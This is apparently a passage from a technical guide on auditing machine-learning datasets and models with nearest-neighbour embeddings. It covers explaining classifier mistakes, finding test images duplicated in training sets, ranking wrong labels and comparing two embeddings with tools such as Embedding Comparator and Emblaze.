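Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, measured how much the choice of vectors can matter. Using CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, they checked how often a test image's nearest training image led to the same answer as the network. The two agreed for 33 per cent of the images with vectors from the network's first layer, and for 88 per cent with vectors from the last. Neighbours were a better guide to a decision when they came from the vectors on which the network based it. The study compared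 layers of one finished network, but the same principle probably applies to stages of training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets a similar condition for retrieving the training texts most similar to a language model's output. The similarity scores are meaningful if they come from the encoder that feeds the prediction, but even then they show "similarity not causation".

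Vectors from before fine-tuning may be better for finding duplicates. Identical pictures get identical vectors either way, but fine-tuning trains a network to tell apart images with different labels, so it could separate two shots of the same loudspeaker if one is labelled "CD player" and the other "cassette player".

### Testing whether a neighbour is a cause

An engineer could paste the hammer onto a workbench to test whether the background caused the mistake, as with the wolf among the huskies. To test whether the upright position caused it, they could lay the hammer flat in the same spot. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a controlled experiment of this kind on CIFAR-10. The researchers planted a small patch in some training images so that the network might associate it with dogs. They then added the patch to test images of ships and measured how many ships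 the network still recognised. Because they had planted the shortcut, they could also check whether their method for explaining mistakes pointed to the patch.

Another test is to delete the neighbours from the training set and retrain. Yadav and Chaudhuri did this for 500 CIFAR-10 test images. With one neighbour deleted, the network's prediction changed for 21 per cent of the images, and with twenty deleted it changed for 19 per cent. If the neighbours had caused the predictions, deleting more of them should have changed more predictions. Much of the change may have come from retraining itself, since two networks trained on the same data often classify some images differently. Yadav and Chaudhuri report no control in which they retrained without deleting anything.

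*Datamodels* (2022) shows what stronger evidence looks like. The researchers trained as many as 300,000 networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10. For each test image *x*, they then fitted a weight θᵢ to every training image *i*, so that the sum of the weights of the images in a subset *S′* predicts how strongly a network trained on that subset will favour the right class:

$$\text{margin}(x; S') \approx \sum_{i \in S'} \theta_i$$

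A margin below zero means a wrong answer. To check the predictions, the researchers removed the training images with the largest weights and retrained the networks. For a fifth of the test images, removing 40 or fewer training images made the networks get the answer wrong. The researchers also tried other ways of choosing images to remove, including taking the nearest ones in an embedding. The best of these methods needed more than 600 removals to get the same result.

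The training images with large weights tended to look like the test image, so similarity and influence overlap. But a person reading a neighbour list can't tell which of the similar images mattered. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports the same problem with diffusion models, which generate pictures. Methods that ranked training images by visual similarity put plausible examples at the top, but did relatively poorly when the researchers measured the effect of removing the selected images. The paper concludes that such visual agreement "is not by itself evidence of faithful attribution".

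### Why so few mistakes mattered

Vasudevan and colleagues remark that the quality of the best models and the small size of the multi-label set had made it "more convenient and practical" to examine every mistake. ResNet-50, with a multi-label accuracy of about 85 per cent, would have made about 3,000 mistakes on the same 20,000 images, giving 30,000 neighbours to read. ViT-3B made about 5,250 apparent mistakes on the full 50,000 images, judged by their original labels. On ImageNetV2, a newer test set, the researchers found more than 900 unreviewed errors by the model and sampled 100 of them. In 47 of those, the model was right or the label was faulty.

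Reviewing a second model takes less work, because the panel has already judged many of that model's answers. The panel had only 198 new answers to review for Greedy Soups, a slightly more accurate classifier.

Even when few mistakes remain, reading their neighbour lists can produce few useful findings per list. Most of the class pairs that ViT-3B confused came up only once or twice, and the most common came up five times, so explaining one mistake seldom explains many others. Vasudevan and colleagues concluded that cleaning or adding data for a few classes would not fix a large share of the mistakes.

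### Faults that leave no recorded mistake

A network that recognises hammers by the workbench underneath them correctly classifies every hammer on a workbench. Reviewing its mistakes can reveal this shortcut only if the test set includes a hammer somewhere else or a workbench without a hammer.

Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge another gap. If an image's label is wrong and every model predicts that label, the image counts as a success and nobody reviews it. The size of this gap can be estimated from figures in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). Seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 validation images, regardless of how any model had done on them. They found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, including the labels on the 3.8 per cent of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

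Without that last group, 48,114 images remain, of which 4,150 had a wrong original label. EVA-02, the most accurate of the ten models tested, matched the original label on about 43,940 images. It gave a correct answer for about 42,570 of the images whose original label was valid, so in at least about 1,370 of the matches, the model and the label were both wrong. A review of EVA-02's recorded mistakes would miss all of these. The 2022 study probably missed fewer such images, because a single differing answer from any of the 70 earlier models would have sent an image to a reviewer.

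A model trained on other data may expose more of ImageNet's wrong labels, since it has had less chance to learn them. The new labels raised EVA-02's accuracy by only 0.05 points, but raised the accuracy of GPT-5.4, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, by 5.1 points. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had annotators re-examine difficult images on which the older GPT-4o disagreed with the team's new labels. The annotators adopted the model's answer or added it to theirs in about half of these cases, even though the labels had already been carefully revised. That share is close to the 44 per cent of supposed mistakes that the 2022 panel threw out.

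### The same review for language models

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, similarly reviewed six sets of physics questions. Physicists examined apparent errors, mainly by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, and attributed 308 of them to a cause. They blamed the question or its reference answer for 194, the grading for 95 and the model for 19. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions written by experts, the model's score rose from 47 to 79 per cent after they corrected the grading and excluded flawed questions.

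The share of real mistakes, 6 per cent, is far below the 56 per cent in the ImageNet review, but the two reviews selected their cases differently. For four of the six sets, Ansari and colleagues examined only questions that the model had failed on every attempt. A capable model may solve a hard question on some attempts, but it will nearly always fail one whose reference answer is wrong, so faulty questions are over-represented in this selection.

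It also leaves out questions on which the model agrees with a wrong reference answer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) has the same limitation. The researchers gave each question to several language models and looked for disagreements, and they describe their count of faulty questions as a lower bound. For their other two sets, Ansari and colleagues had experts check every selected question, including those the model answered correctly. This removes the limitation for those questions but requires more reading. They covered only 56 of the 70 challenges in one of the sets, partly because expert time was limited.

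These newer reviews repeat the expert checking done in 2022 but don't trace mistakes to neighbouring training examples. Outside researchers couldn't do that for a commercial model such as GPT-5.6-Sol, because they don't have access to its training data or internal vectors.

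## Finding test examples that also appear in the training data

Vasudevan and colleagues found copies of ImageNet validation images in the training set while trying to explain a classifier's mistakes. Searching for such copies deliberately is easier, because a copy's vector should lie very close to the original's. A program can pair each test image with its nearest training image and sort the pairs by distance, so that a person can check the closest pairs first.

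These copies matter because a test should measure how well a model handles examples it hasn't seen. If the model has memorised a training image and its label, it can get the test copy right without having learned anything general.

### One neighbour per test image

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do we train on test data?*, searched CIFAR-10 and its companion CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten. Each has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all 32 by 32 pixels. Both come from Tiny Images, a set of about 80 million images gathered by web search.

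Comparing pixels finds exact copies but can miss a picture that someone has shifted, stretched or recoloured. Barz and Denzler therefore trained a small neural network on each training set and took the vectors from its global average pooling layer, near the output. Training included randomly altered versions of each image, which encouraged the network to give altered copies similar vectors. They scaled the vectors to length 1 and found the nearest training image to each test image by Euclidean distance.

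One person inspected the image pairs in order of increasing distance. For each pair, the screen showed both images, the distance between them and a picture of their pixel differences. The person then put the pair into one of four categories.

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | Almost all pixels are approximately identical |
| Near-duplicate | Both images come from the same camera shot, with changes such as a shift in colour or position |
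| Very similar | The contents differ, but a viewer notices only at second glance |
| Different | Anything else |

The person sorting the pairs stopped after putting 20 in a row into the last category. Barz and Denzler counted pairs in the other three categories as duplicates, and also searched for duplicates within each test set. The table gives their counts and the results for one network, ResNet-110.

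| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates between test and training sets | 286 | 891 |
| Duplicates within the test set | 39 | 104 |
| Both, as a share of the test set | 3.3% | 10% |
| Error rate on test images with a training duplicate | 0% | 2.9% |
| Error rate on the original test set | 5.26% | 26.05% |
| Error rate after replacing the duplicates | 5.77% | 29.24% |

According to the paper's summary, 3.3 and 10 per cent of test images have duplicates in the training set, but these figures also include duplicates within the test set. Without those duplicates, the shares are 2.9 and 8.9 per cent.

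Barz and Denzler don't report how many pairs the person read, but the stopping rule limits the possible range. At most 19 "different" pairs in a row can have come before each duplicate, so the person read between 306 and 5,740 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 pairs.

### How much the duplicates changed the scores

Barz and Denzler replaced the duplicates with new pictures from Tiny Images and tested six networks on the revised test sets. The error rate rose by an average of 0.41 percentage points for CIFAR-10 and 2.73 for CIFAR-100. The networks' ranking hardly changed, though two that had been 0.01 points apart on CIFAR-10 swapped places.

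Some of this rise occurred because the replacement images were harder. ResNet-110 made 526 errors on the original CIFAR-10 test set, none of them on the 286 images with training duplicates. Deleting those images would have raised its error rate only from 5.26 to 5.41 per cent. With the replacements it made 577 errors, so it must have misclassified at least 51 of the 325 replacement images, or 16 per cent. For CIFAR-100, deletion alone would have raised the error rate from 26.05 to about 28.3 per cent, which accounts for most of the reported increase. The duplicates had therefore inflated the CIFAR-100 scores considerably and the CIFAR-10 scores only slightly.

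Duplicates with conflicting labels, like those in ImageNet, don't inflate test scores the way duplicates with matching labels can. Char, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *From benchmark to user*, found near-duplicates in the training set for 259 of 1,500 test photographs of mouths. Only 57 of the 259 pairs had identical labels, and removing the duplicated photographs changed the model's main score by 0.001, on a scale with a maximum of 1. In a set of ear photographs from Chile, 84 of 160 test images had near-duplicates in training, and *Towards reliable use of artificial intelligence to classify otitis media* reports that models scored significantly higher on those 84 than on the rest. An auditor who finds a duplicate should therefore compare the labels before assuming that it raised the score.

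### What twenty misses in a row can show

Suppose that a share *p* of the unread pairs are duplicates, in random order. The chance that the next 20 pairs include none is

$$(1-p)^{20}$$

The last column of the table gives the shortest run of misses that has less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring.

| Share of duplicates among unread pairs | Chance of 20 misses in a row | Misses needed |
|---|---|---|
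| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 14% | 5% | 20 |

The rule stops a search even sooner than the middle column suggests, because each further pair is another chance for the search to end. If 5 per cent of the pairs were duplicates throughout, a reader would stop after 36 pairs on average, having found about two duplicates.

Sorting the pairs by distance makes the rule more reasonable. Duplicates are common at the top of the list, so a run of 20 misses is very unlikely there, and they become rarer as the distance grows. When a run occurs, the share of duplicates at that point is probably below 14 per cent, and it should be lower still among the pairs that follow.

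Even if only a small share of the unread pairs are duplicates, a long list can contain many of them. Suppose 5 per cent of pairs are duplicates at the point where the reader stops. If that share halves with every further 100 pairs, the reader will miss about seven duplicates, but if it halves every 1,000 pairs, the reader will miss about 70. The run of non-duplicates that led the reader to stop looks the same in both cases. The reader could estimate how many duplicates remain by checking 300 of the unread pairs at random. Even if none were duplicates, the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence would still be nearly 100 for CIFAR-10.

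### Why another group counted 8 per cent

In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2018) found that about 800 CIFAR-10 test images, or 8 per cent of the test set, had near-duplicates in the training set. For every test image, they looked at the ten nearest training images by pixel distance and the ten nearest by SSIM, a measure of similarity in local structure. They inspected up to 200,000 pairs in total, without stopping early. They counted two images as near-duplicates if both showed the same object in the same pose, allowing for small shifts and for changes in zoom, colour and stretch.

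Barz and Denzler note that this is more than twice their own figure, but don't explain the difference. Their stopping rule could account for much of it. If the 800 images include their 286, the other 514 make up at least 5 per cent of the pairs that their reader never saw. A run of 20 misses is quite likely at that rate. However, sorting should have put many of the 514 near the front of the unread pairs, making such a run less likely, so other differences probably contributed. The two groups used different measures of distance and different definitions of a duplicate, and Barz and Denzler would have missed any duplicate that was only a test image's second-nearest neighbour. Comparing their published list of duplicates with the other group's 800 images could show how much each difference mattered.

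Most classifiers got 99 to 100 per cent of the 800 images right. If the 800 include the 286, a classifier that scored 99 per cent must have got at least 98 per cent of the other 514 right. Many of the networks scored about 93 per cent on the whole test set, so the 514 were unusually easy, as duplicates would be. Photographs with close lookalikes may also be easy for other reasons, such as showing a car from its most common angle.

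Even the higher count has little effect on the overall score. If a network gets all the duplicates right and a share *a* of the other images, its accuracy is

$$0.08 \times 1 + 0.92 \times a$$

If the accuracy is 93 per cent, *a* is 92.4 per cent. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) gives the same 0.6-point difference. The same kind of network lost about 8 points on a new test set that Recht and colleagues drew from Tiny Images, so the duplicates explain only a small part of that loss.

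### A document collection with 400,000 pages

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, October 2026) reports a much larger search in which people read only a small sample of the pairs. RVL-CDIP is the standard test for software that sorts scanned documents by type. Its 400,000 pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies and fall into 16 categories, with 320,000 for training and 40,000 each for validation and testing.

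Larson and Leach looked for two kinds of duplicate. One is a second scan of the same document, which may differ in noise or distortion. The other is a template match, such as one order form filled in for two different orders. They count template matches because the task is to recognise a document's type, which depends largely on its layout, and a model trained on one copy of a form has already seen that layout. Counting them makes sense if the test is meant to show how a model handles unfamiliar documents, but a company that receives the same forms every week might reasonably want them in its test.

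The search had two stages:

1. **Filter.** CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, turned each page into a vector of 512 numbers. Larson and Leach computed the cosine similarity between every test page and every training page, 12.8 billion values in all, and kept the ten nearest training pages for each test page.
2. **Refine.** One program found distinctive points on each page and another matched them between the two pages of a pair. A third compared the recognised text, giving high scores to pairs that shared long passages. A pair counted as a duplicate if it had at least 100 matching points and a text similarity of at least 0.2.

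To set these two thresholds, Larson and Leach judged a sample of pairs by eye. They took 50 test pages from each category and paired each page with two of its ten candidates, the nearest and one chosen at random. Removing repeats left 1,528 pairs. They were unsure about 56 of these and judged 403 of the other 1,472 to be duplicates. The program found 83 per cent of the 403, with no false positives.

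At ten seconds a pair, one person could read this sample in a little over four hours, but reading all 400,000 candidate pairs would take about 1,100 hours. Using the program avoids most of that reading, but it misses about one in six of the duplicate pairs among the candidates, plus any that the filter left out, so Larson and Leach describe their totals as lower bounds. They also measured the program's accuracy on the pairs they had used to tune it, so it would probably do slightly worse on new ones.

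The program found a counterpart in the training set for 14,076 test pages, or 35.2 per cent. The table shows how this percentage varied between categories, along with the share of labels that a separate review found to be faulty.

| Category | Test pages with a counterpart in training | Faulty labels |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 82.2% | 3.4% |
| Invoice | 68.8% | 14.9% |
| Questionnaire | 61.6% | 14.4% |
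| Résumé | 57.6% | 1.5% |
| Letter | 11.9% | 31.3% |
| Email | 7.0% | 9.5% |
| Handwritten | 4.0% | 12.7% |
| File folder | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| All 16 categories | 35.2% | 10.5% |

Categories full of standard forms have the most duplicates, because organisations reuse the same templates. Across the 16 categories, the duplication rate has almost no correlation with the rate of wrong labels, so checking the categories with the most duplicates would be a poor way to find wrong labels.

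The validation set had nearly the same rate of duplication as the test set, 35.4 per cent. This suggests that the duplicates are spread evenly through the collection, so dividing the pages again at random would not help. Larson and Leach instead removed the duplicates, corrected the labels and repaired other defects. The 13 models they then retrained were 0.9 to 2.9 points more accurate than before, but this doesn't isolate the effect of removing the duplicates.

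### Ranking duplicates and wrong labels

Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Self-Supervision for Data Quality Audits*, apply the same idea to several kinds of fault. Their tool, SelfClean, first trains a network on the collection under inspection without using its labels. By default it uses a method called DINO, which teaches the network to give matching outputs for different views of the same image. SelfClean then measures the distance between two vectors as

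$$\mathrm{dist}(a,b) = \frac{1-\cos(a,b)}{2}$$

which runs from 0 to 1. To find duplicates, it ranks every pair of images by this distance, smallest first.

To find wrong labels, it looks up two neighbours of each image, the nearest with the same label and the nearest with any other label. Write *m*₌ for the distance to the first and *m*≠ for the distance to the second. The image's score is

$$s = \frac{m_{\neq}^2}{m_{=}^2 + m_{\neq}^2}$$

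A low score means that the image is closer to another class than to its own, and the person reads the lowest scores first. Here are three invented photographs, all labelled "wolf":

| Photograph | Distance to nearest "wolf" | Distance to nearest other label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical wolf | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| A husky with the wrong label | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A husky with the wrong label, and a near-copy with the same wrong label | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

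The ranking correctly puts the second photograph near the top. The third has the same wrong label but ends up near the bottom because its copy has that label too. It therefore helps to remove duplicates before looking for wrong labels. A correctly labelled photograph of an unusually coloured wolf could also have the distances in the second row, so a person still has to look at it.

Gröger and colleagues estimate that SelfClean reduces the number of inspections by a factor of 5 to 50, depending on the kind of fault and the comparison. In one experiment, they planted faults in STL-10, a collection of ordinary photographs, and compared SelfClean's inspection order with a random one. Averaged over all the fractions of the faults that a person might want to find, SelfClean's order required 1.8 per cent as many inspections as the random order for duplicates and 21.5 per cent as many for wrong labels.

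The saving on duplicates is smaller than it sounds because it is measured against searching pairs in random order, which is very inefficient. The 5,000 original images alone form about 12.5 million pairs, and 1.8 per cent of those is 225,000. Most of the pairs are read to find the last few duplicates, which are far down the list, so someone who needed to find only the majority would read far fewer.

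Real errors can be harder to rank than planted ones. Gröger and colleagues tested the label ranking on ImageNet validation images that other researchers had already checked. About 4.4 per cent of these had wrong labels. The ranking's average precision, roughly the share of real errors among the images read so far, was between 8 and 9 per cent. That is about twice the figure for random order, but a person would still read more than ten images for each error. Average precision was 47.8 per cent on Food-101N, a set of food photographs in which 18.5 per cent of the checked images had wrong labels.

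### Why a distance threshold is not enough

Barz and Denzler decided against replacing manual inspection with a program that labels every pair below some distance a duplicate, because a threshold high enough to include most duplicates would also include many pairs of different images.

Duplicates are hard to find by distance because the same distance means different things for different pictures. Two chest X-rays of different patients in the standard pose can be closer together than a holiday photograph and a cropped copy of it. When Gröger and colleagues planted altered copies in a collection of X-rays, average precision in finding them was only 0.4 per cent. The closest pairs included some unrecorded real duplicates and other images in highly standardised poses.

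Sometimes no clear gap separates duplicates from pairs that are merely similar, so there is no obvious place to set a threshold. After finding their 259 duplicated photographs of mouths, Char and colleagues adjusted for brightness and contrast and found 163 more candidate pairs, which formed "a continuum with no natural threshold". The thresholds for RVL-CDIP worked better because they applied to matched points and shared text rather than to the distance between vectors, and because people had judged over a thousand pairs to set them.

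### Faults that nobody has named

All these searches depend on knowing what to look for. When the target is duplicates, a program can sort pairs by a score, and a person can judge a pair in seconds and recognise when few duplicates are left. There is no such score for a fault that nobody has thought of, and seeing 20 ordinary pairs in a row is no reason to stop looking for one.

Larson and Leach had seven volunteers inspect all 400,000 pages of RVL-CDIP, which took about two years. They did this by hand because automatic methods rely on wrong labels being rare, and RVL-CDIP's were common and systematic. For example, 84 per cent of the 3,878 pages that the team moved out of "letter" were memos. A memo labelled "letter" is probably close to other memos with the same wrong label, so SelfClean could easily miss the error.

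The full review also revealed a pattern that nobody was looking for. Press releases appeared in both "news article" and "presentation", more often in the second. The reviewers noticed this only after reading many pages from both categories. Now that they have described the pattern, a program could rank every page by its similarity to a known press release, which would make finding the rest almost as easy as finding duplicates.

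Another fault was that the identification codes lawyers stamped on about 92 per cent of the pages during the lawsuits gave clues to the pages' categories. A program using only features of these codes, such as their position and digits, could name the right category for 69 per cent of the test pages, compared with about 6 per cent by guessing. Someone reading the closest pairs first would have no reason to mark any of them because of the codes, since nearly every page has one.

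## Comparing two embeddings without choosing words in advance

Comparing an embedding with a second embedding of the same items can help find faults that nobody thought to test for. A program looks up each item's nearest neighbours in both embeddings, measures how much the two lists differ and sorts the items by that difference. A person then reads the lists at the extremes of the ranking, without having to guess in advance which items the model represents badly.

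The second embedding might come from an earlier version of the model, the same model trained on other data, or a competing model. After their interviews, Boggust and colleagues built the Embedding Comparator around this idea, and Sivaraman and colleagues built Emblaze around much the same idea.

### Scoring the overlap

For each item *w*, the Embedding Comparator divides the number of neighbours that the two lists share by the number that appear in either list:

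$$J(w)=\frac{|N_1(w)\cap N_2(w)|}{|N_1(w)\cup N_2(w)|}$$

Here *N*₁(*w*) and *N*₂(*w*) are the item's *k* nearest neighbours in the two embeddings. The score, called the Jaccard similarity, is 0 when the lists share no items and 1 when they have the same items. Suppose *k* is 5 and the word is "mouse". An embedding trained on old books might give the neighbours rat, cat, mole, squirrel and hare, while one trained on modern web pages might give rat, cat, keyboard, cursor and screen. The lists share two words and contain eight distinct words in total, so the score is 2/8 = 0.25.

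Other researchers divide the number of shared neighbours by *k*, which gives 2/5 = 0.4 for the same lists. *Link Prediction or Perdition* (2026), a study of how much embeddings vary between training runs, notes that this measure and the Jaccard score carry the same information when both lists have *k* members. With *s* shared neighbours, the Jaccard score is *s*/(2*k* − *s*), which is lower than *s*/*k* when the lists partly overlap. For example, a Jaccard score of 0.5 means that the lists share two-thirds of their members.

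Because the score uses only the names on the lists, the two embeddings can have different numbers of dimensions, and nobody has to rotate one to match the other. Two unrelated embeddings would share a few neighbours by chance. *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability* (2026) estimates the expected share as about *k* divided by the number of other items. For lists of 50 in a vocabulary of 6,121 words, that is 0.8 per cent, or less than half a word per list on average.

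The score ignores order and distance. If "hare" drops out of the list for "mouse", the score is the same whether it fell to sixth place or to six-thousandth. *embComp* (Heimerl, Kralj and colleagues, 2019) describes another comparison tool, which adds a measure called spread. It takes an item's *n* nearest neighbours in one embedding and reports the worst rank any of them has in the other. If the lowest-ranked of the five old neighbours of "mouse" is twelfth in the modern embedding, the spread is 12 and the nearby words have merely changed order. A spread of 3,000 means at least one old neighbour has moved far away.

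*Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) averages the Jaccard score over all items to compare recent embedding models. The average measures how much two models differ, but an engineer who is debugging needs each item's score to see where they differ.

### Short lists and long lists

The choice of *k* affects which items get the highest and lowest scores. The table gives approximate scores for two invented words. The first belongs to a tight group of 13 words that stays intact while every word around the group changes. The second belongs to a group of 101 words that stays together, but whose members change order completely.

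| Word's group | *k* = 12 | *k* = 50 | *k* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 words, new surroundings | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 101 words, new order | 0.06 | 0.33 | 1.00 |

Boggust and colleagues found examples of both when they compared English books from 1900–1910 with books from 1990–2000. When *k* was 12, the highest-scoring words included "que", whose neighbours in both embeddings were a small set of French words, although the embeddings came from English text. When *k* was 100, they included days and months such as "tuesday" and "april". The tool's default *k* is 50, which its makers chose because it gave useful results in their own examples.

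An average score can hide this sensitivity. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) compares image vectors before and after the step that converts them for use by a language model. With one way of preparing the vectors, the average share of neighbours kept was 55 or 56 per cent for lists of 10, 50 and 100. But the scores of individual images varied more when the lists were short. The standard deviation was 0.16 at *k* = 10 and 0.11 at *k* = 100. In a list of ten, each lost neighbour lowers the score by ten percentage points, so some of the lowest scores will be due to chance. An item that scores low at several values of *k* is a safer choice to inspect.

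### What the extremes contained

"Embedding Comparator" includes an example that resembles ordinary debugging. In this example, developed with a machine-learning researcher, a network refined general-purpose word vectors on film reviews to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The neighbours of "bore" changed from words such as "bears" and "carry" to "dull" and "waste", as intended. The digits also moved, "7" towards positive adjectives and "2", "3" and "4" towards negative ones, because reviewers give marks out of ten. That suits review classification, but would probably do harm if somebody reused the vectors for texts about prices or dates.

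The comparison also showed that "generous" had become more negative, which nobody had expected. The researcher found the reason by searching the training reviews, where critics would give a film two stars and call even that "overly generous".

Heimerl and colleagues found a more familiar kind of fault. They compared two methods of embedding 5,402 authors of visualisation papers according to who had written with whom. Many authors shared 9 to 15 of their 15 nearest neighbours across the two embeddings, but some shared two or fewer. These authors had published very little, so the methods had few co-authorship links to use. One method packed them into a dense region, while the other scattered them among unrelated authors, which would be a serious flaw in a program that suggests related researchers. An engineer might well have suspected authors with few papers from the start, but the comparison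 identified them without anyone having to suspect them first.

Heimerl and colleagues also embedded 1,477 papers twice, once from their abstracts and once from their full texts. Only 29 papers had the same nearest neighbour in both embeddings, though about one would be expected by chance. They then read papers whose 30 nearest neighbours in one embedding included none of their 30 in the other. "Sequential Document Visualization" was near papers about high-dimensional data in general in the abstract embedding, and near papers about visualising text in the full-text embedding. They took this as a sign that full texts capture narrower topics. However, they describe only two such papers and support the conclusion mainly with clusters on a plot.

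Some discoveries depended on a person's curiosity as well as on the score. Heimerl and colleagues worked with literary linguists to compare books from 1475–1700 with Wikipedia, using the 20,000 most common words. The lowest scores led them to "cup", which had moved from drinking vessels to trophies, and "crisis", which had moved from illness to finance and conflict. But they noticed "parent" while looking at family terms, which had mostly stayed stable. On a plot of the Wikipedia embedding, "parent" lay apart from the other family terms, and its neighbours were "subsidiary", "ownership" and "acquisition". They attributed this more to Wikipedia's coverage of companies than to any change in English.

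### A trial with 15 people

Boggust and colleagues tested their tool, the Embedding Comparator, on 15 people who had worked with embeddings: eight graduate students, four machine-learning engineers and three postdoctoral researchers. Each spent half of a 60- to 90-minute video call with the tool and half with a computational notebook, a document for writing and running short pieces of code. The order was assigned at random, and seven started with the tool and eight with the notebook. Participants looked for similarities and differences between embeddings of English from 1800–1810 and 1990–2000. The notebook came with code for drawing projections and printing neighbour lists, and participants could add their own code or use other tools.

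The researchers then went through the recordings and counted an "insight" whenever a participant said that a word or type of word had a meaningfully similar or different representation in the two embeddings. A "theory" was a reason for an insight, or a wish to consult the original data or models to understand it. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Measure | Notebook | Embedding Comparator | *p* |
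|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to first insight | 8:13 (7:54) | 1:16 (1:20) | 0.003 |
| Insights | 4.1 (3.3) | 10.7 (6.6) | 0.004 |
| Theories | 0.3 (0.5) | 1.7 (1.6) | 0.001 |

The *p*-values come from paired *t*-tests, which compare each participant's two results. Each *p*-value is the probability of an average difference at least this large if the choice of interface had no effect. The tests were one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the tool's favour. Two-tailed tests would double the values, to 0.008 at most, so chance would still be an unlikely explanation.

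### How people guessed in the notebook

Nine participants used the notebook much as people inspect a single embedding, thinking of words that might have changed since 1800 and comparing their neighbours. One looked for words with two very different meanings. Another, who was Arab, looked up "Arab". Boggust and colleagues report that people working this way rarely found anything unexpected and were often frustrated at having to rely on intuition. One participant wished for "some 1800s and 1900s history knowledge".

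With the tool, participants started from the sorted lists. Seven noticed that "aids" had moved from "help" to the disease, and seven noticed that words such as "volume" and "logic" had shifted towards mathematics. Reading the stable items was also useful, as ten participants remarked that numbers or religious words had stayed much the same.

Thirteen of the 15 participants still guessed some words, using the tool's search bar to look up ones that occurred to them along the way. One participant saw that the neighbours of "content" related to satisfaction in one embedding and to substances in the other, and wondered whether both embeddings contained both meanings but *k* was too small to show it. Raising *k* left the lists very different, so the participant proposed instead that one collection had more scientific text. The ranking had prompted this hypothesis, whereas people using the notebook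 had needed one like it at the start.

### How far to trust the result

Participants reached their first insight about six times sooner with the tool, but had only 2.6 times as many insights overall. Not having to write code probably explains part of the faster start. Boggust and colleagues report that three participants wrote no code of their own in the notebook, and only four felt that their code had helped them understand the embeddings.

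For the same reason, the trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the overlap score and how much from the display. One participant independently wrote code for a similar score in the notebook, but it was too slow for more than 40 words. A notebook with the scores already computed and sorted would have been a better test of the score. If people had done nearly as well with that notebook as with the display, an engineer could get most of the benefit from a short script.

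The tool's makers recruited participants within their own organisation, ran the sessions and counted the insights. They don't mention independent counters, and anyone watching a recording could presumably see which interface was in use. An insight didn't have to be true, or new to anyone else. The tool shows everyone the same lists by default, so many of the roughly 160 insights must have been repeats, as the seven mentions of "aids" suggest. Fifteen people guessing separately might together find more than the totals imply, but the researchers don't report how many different findings each interface produced.

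The vocabulary also contained only 6,121 words, each among the 10,000 most common in all five selected decades. That filter removed rare words, which are among the most likely to have poor vectors. The participants were looking for differences rather than faults, so the trial is fairly good evidence that sorting by overlap helps people find changes, but only indirect evidence that it helps them debug.

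### Grouping items that change together

Even a sorted list can take a long time to read if one cause has affected many items. When a model has misplaced 17 musical instruments in the same way, someone has to read 17 neighbour lists to find one problem. Emblaze tries to present such items as a group.

For each item *x*, the program finds the neighbours that *x* gains in the second embedding, *G*ₓ, and those that it loses, *L*ₓ. Sivaraman and colleagues define the distance between two items as

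$$d(x,y)=\tfrac12\Bigl[\bigl(1-J(G_x,G_y)\bigr)+\bigl(1-J(L_x,L_y)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where *J* is again the number of shared members divided by the number in either set. Suppose "flute" gains piccolo, bagpipe and oboe, while "trumpet" gains piccolo, bagpipe and tuba. They share two gains out of four, so the first term is 0.5. If "flute" loses champagne and glass while "trumpet" loses elephant and announce, the second term is 1 and the distance is 0.75. Had they lost the same neighbours, it would have been 0.25.

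Emblaze then merges the closest items into groups of various sizes. It ranks the groups by how consistently their members gained and lost the same neighbours, how much the relations inside the group changed, and how many neighbours the members share. The user sees the top groups as suggestions, filtered to the part of the plot on the screen. For a chosen group, Emblaze also lists the neighbours its members most often gained or lost.

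The method addresses a weakness of scoring items one at a time. If the 17 instruments move together to a different part of the space, each keeps the other 16 as neighbours. With *k* = 20, every instrument would score at least 16/24, or 0.67, so none would appear among the most changed items. Emblaze's default of 100 neighbours leaves room for 84 items from outside the group, so the move becomes visible. A group of more than 100 items could still move unnoticed.

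### Three researchers with their own data

Sivaraman and colleagues tried Emblaze with three researchers, who each spent two to two and a half hours analysing their own data. One was training a model to tell breast cancer lesions from normal tissue and brought 1,500 mammogram patches. The researcher made five UMAP plots of the same embedding, each from a different random start. Emblaze draws a line from each point's position on one plot to its position on another, and one very long line ran between the two main clusters. It belonged to a patch labelled as a lesion, which four of the five plots placed among normal tissue. The researcher concluded that the label was probably wrong and the model right.

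The find is plausible, but it isn't an example of comparing two embeddings, and the suggestions didn't contribute to it. Sivaraman and colleagues think the researcher would probably have missed the patch on any single plot. But colouring one of the four plots by label might have exposed it, and so might searching for items closer to another label than to their own. Sivaraman and colleagues don't report that a radiologist checked the patch.

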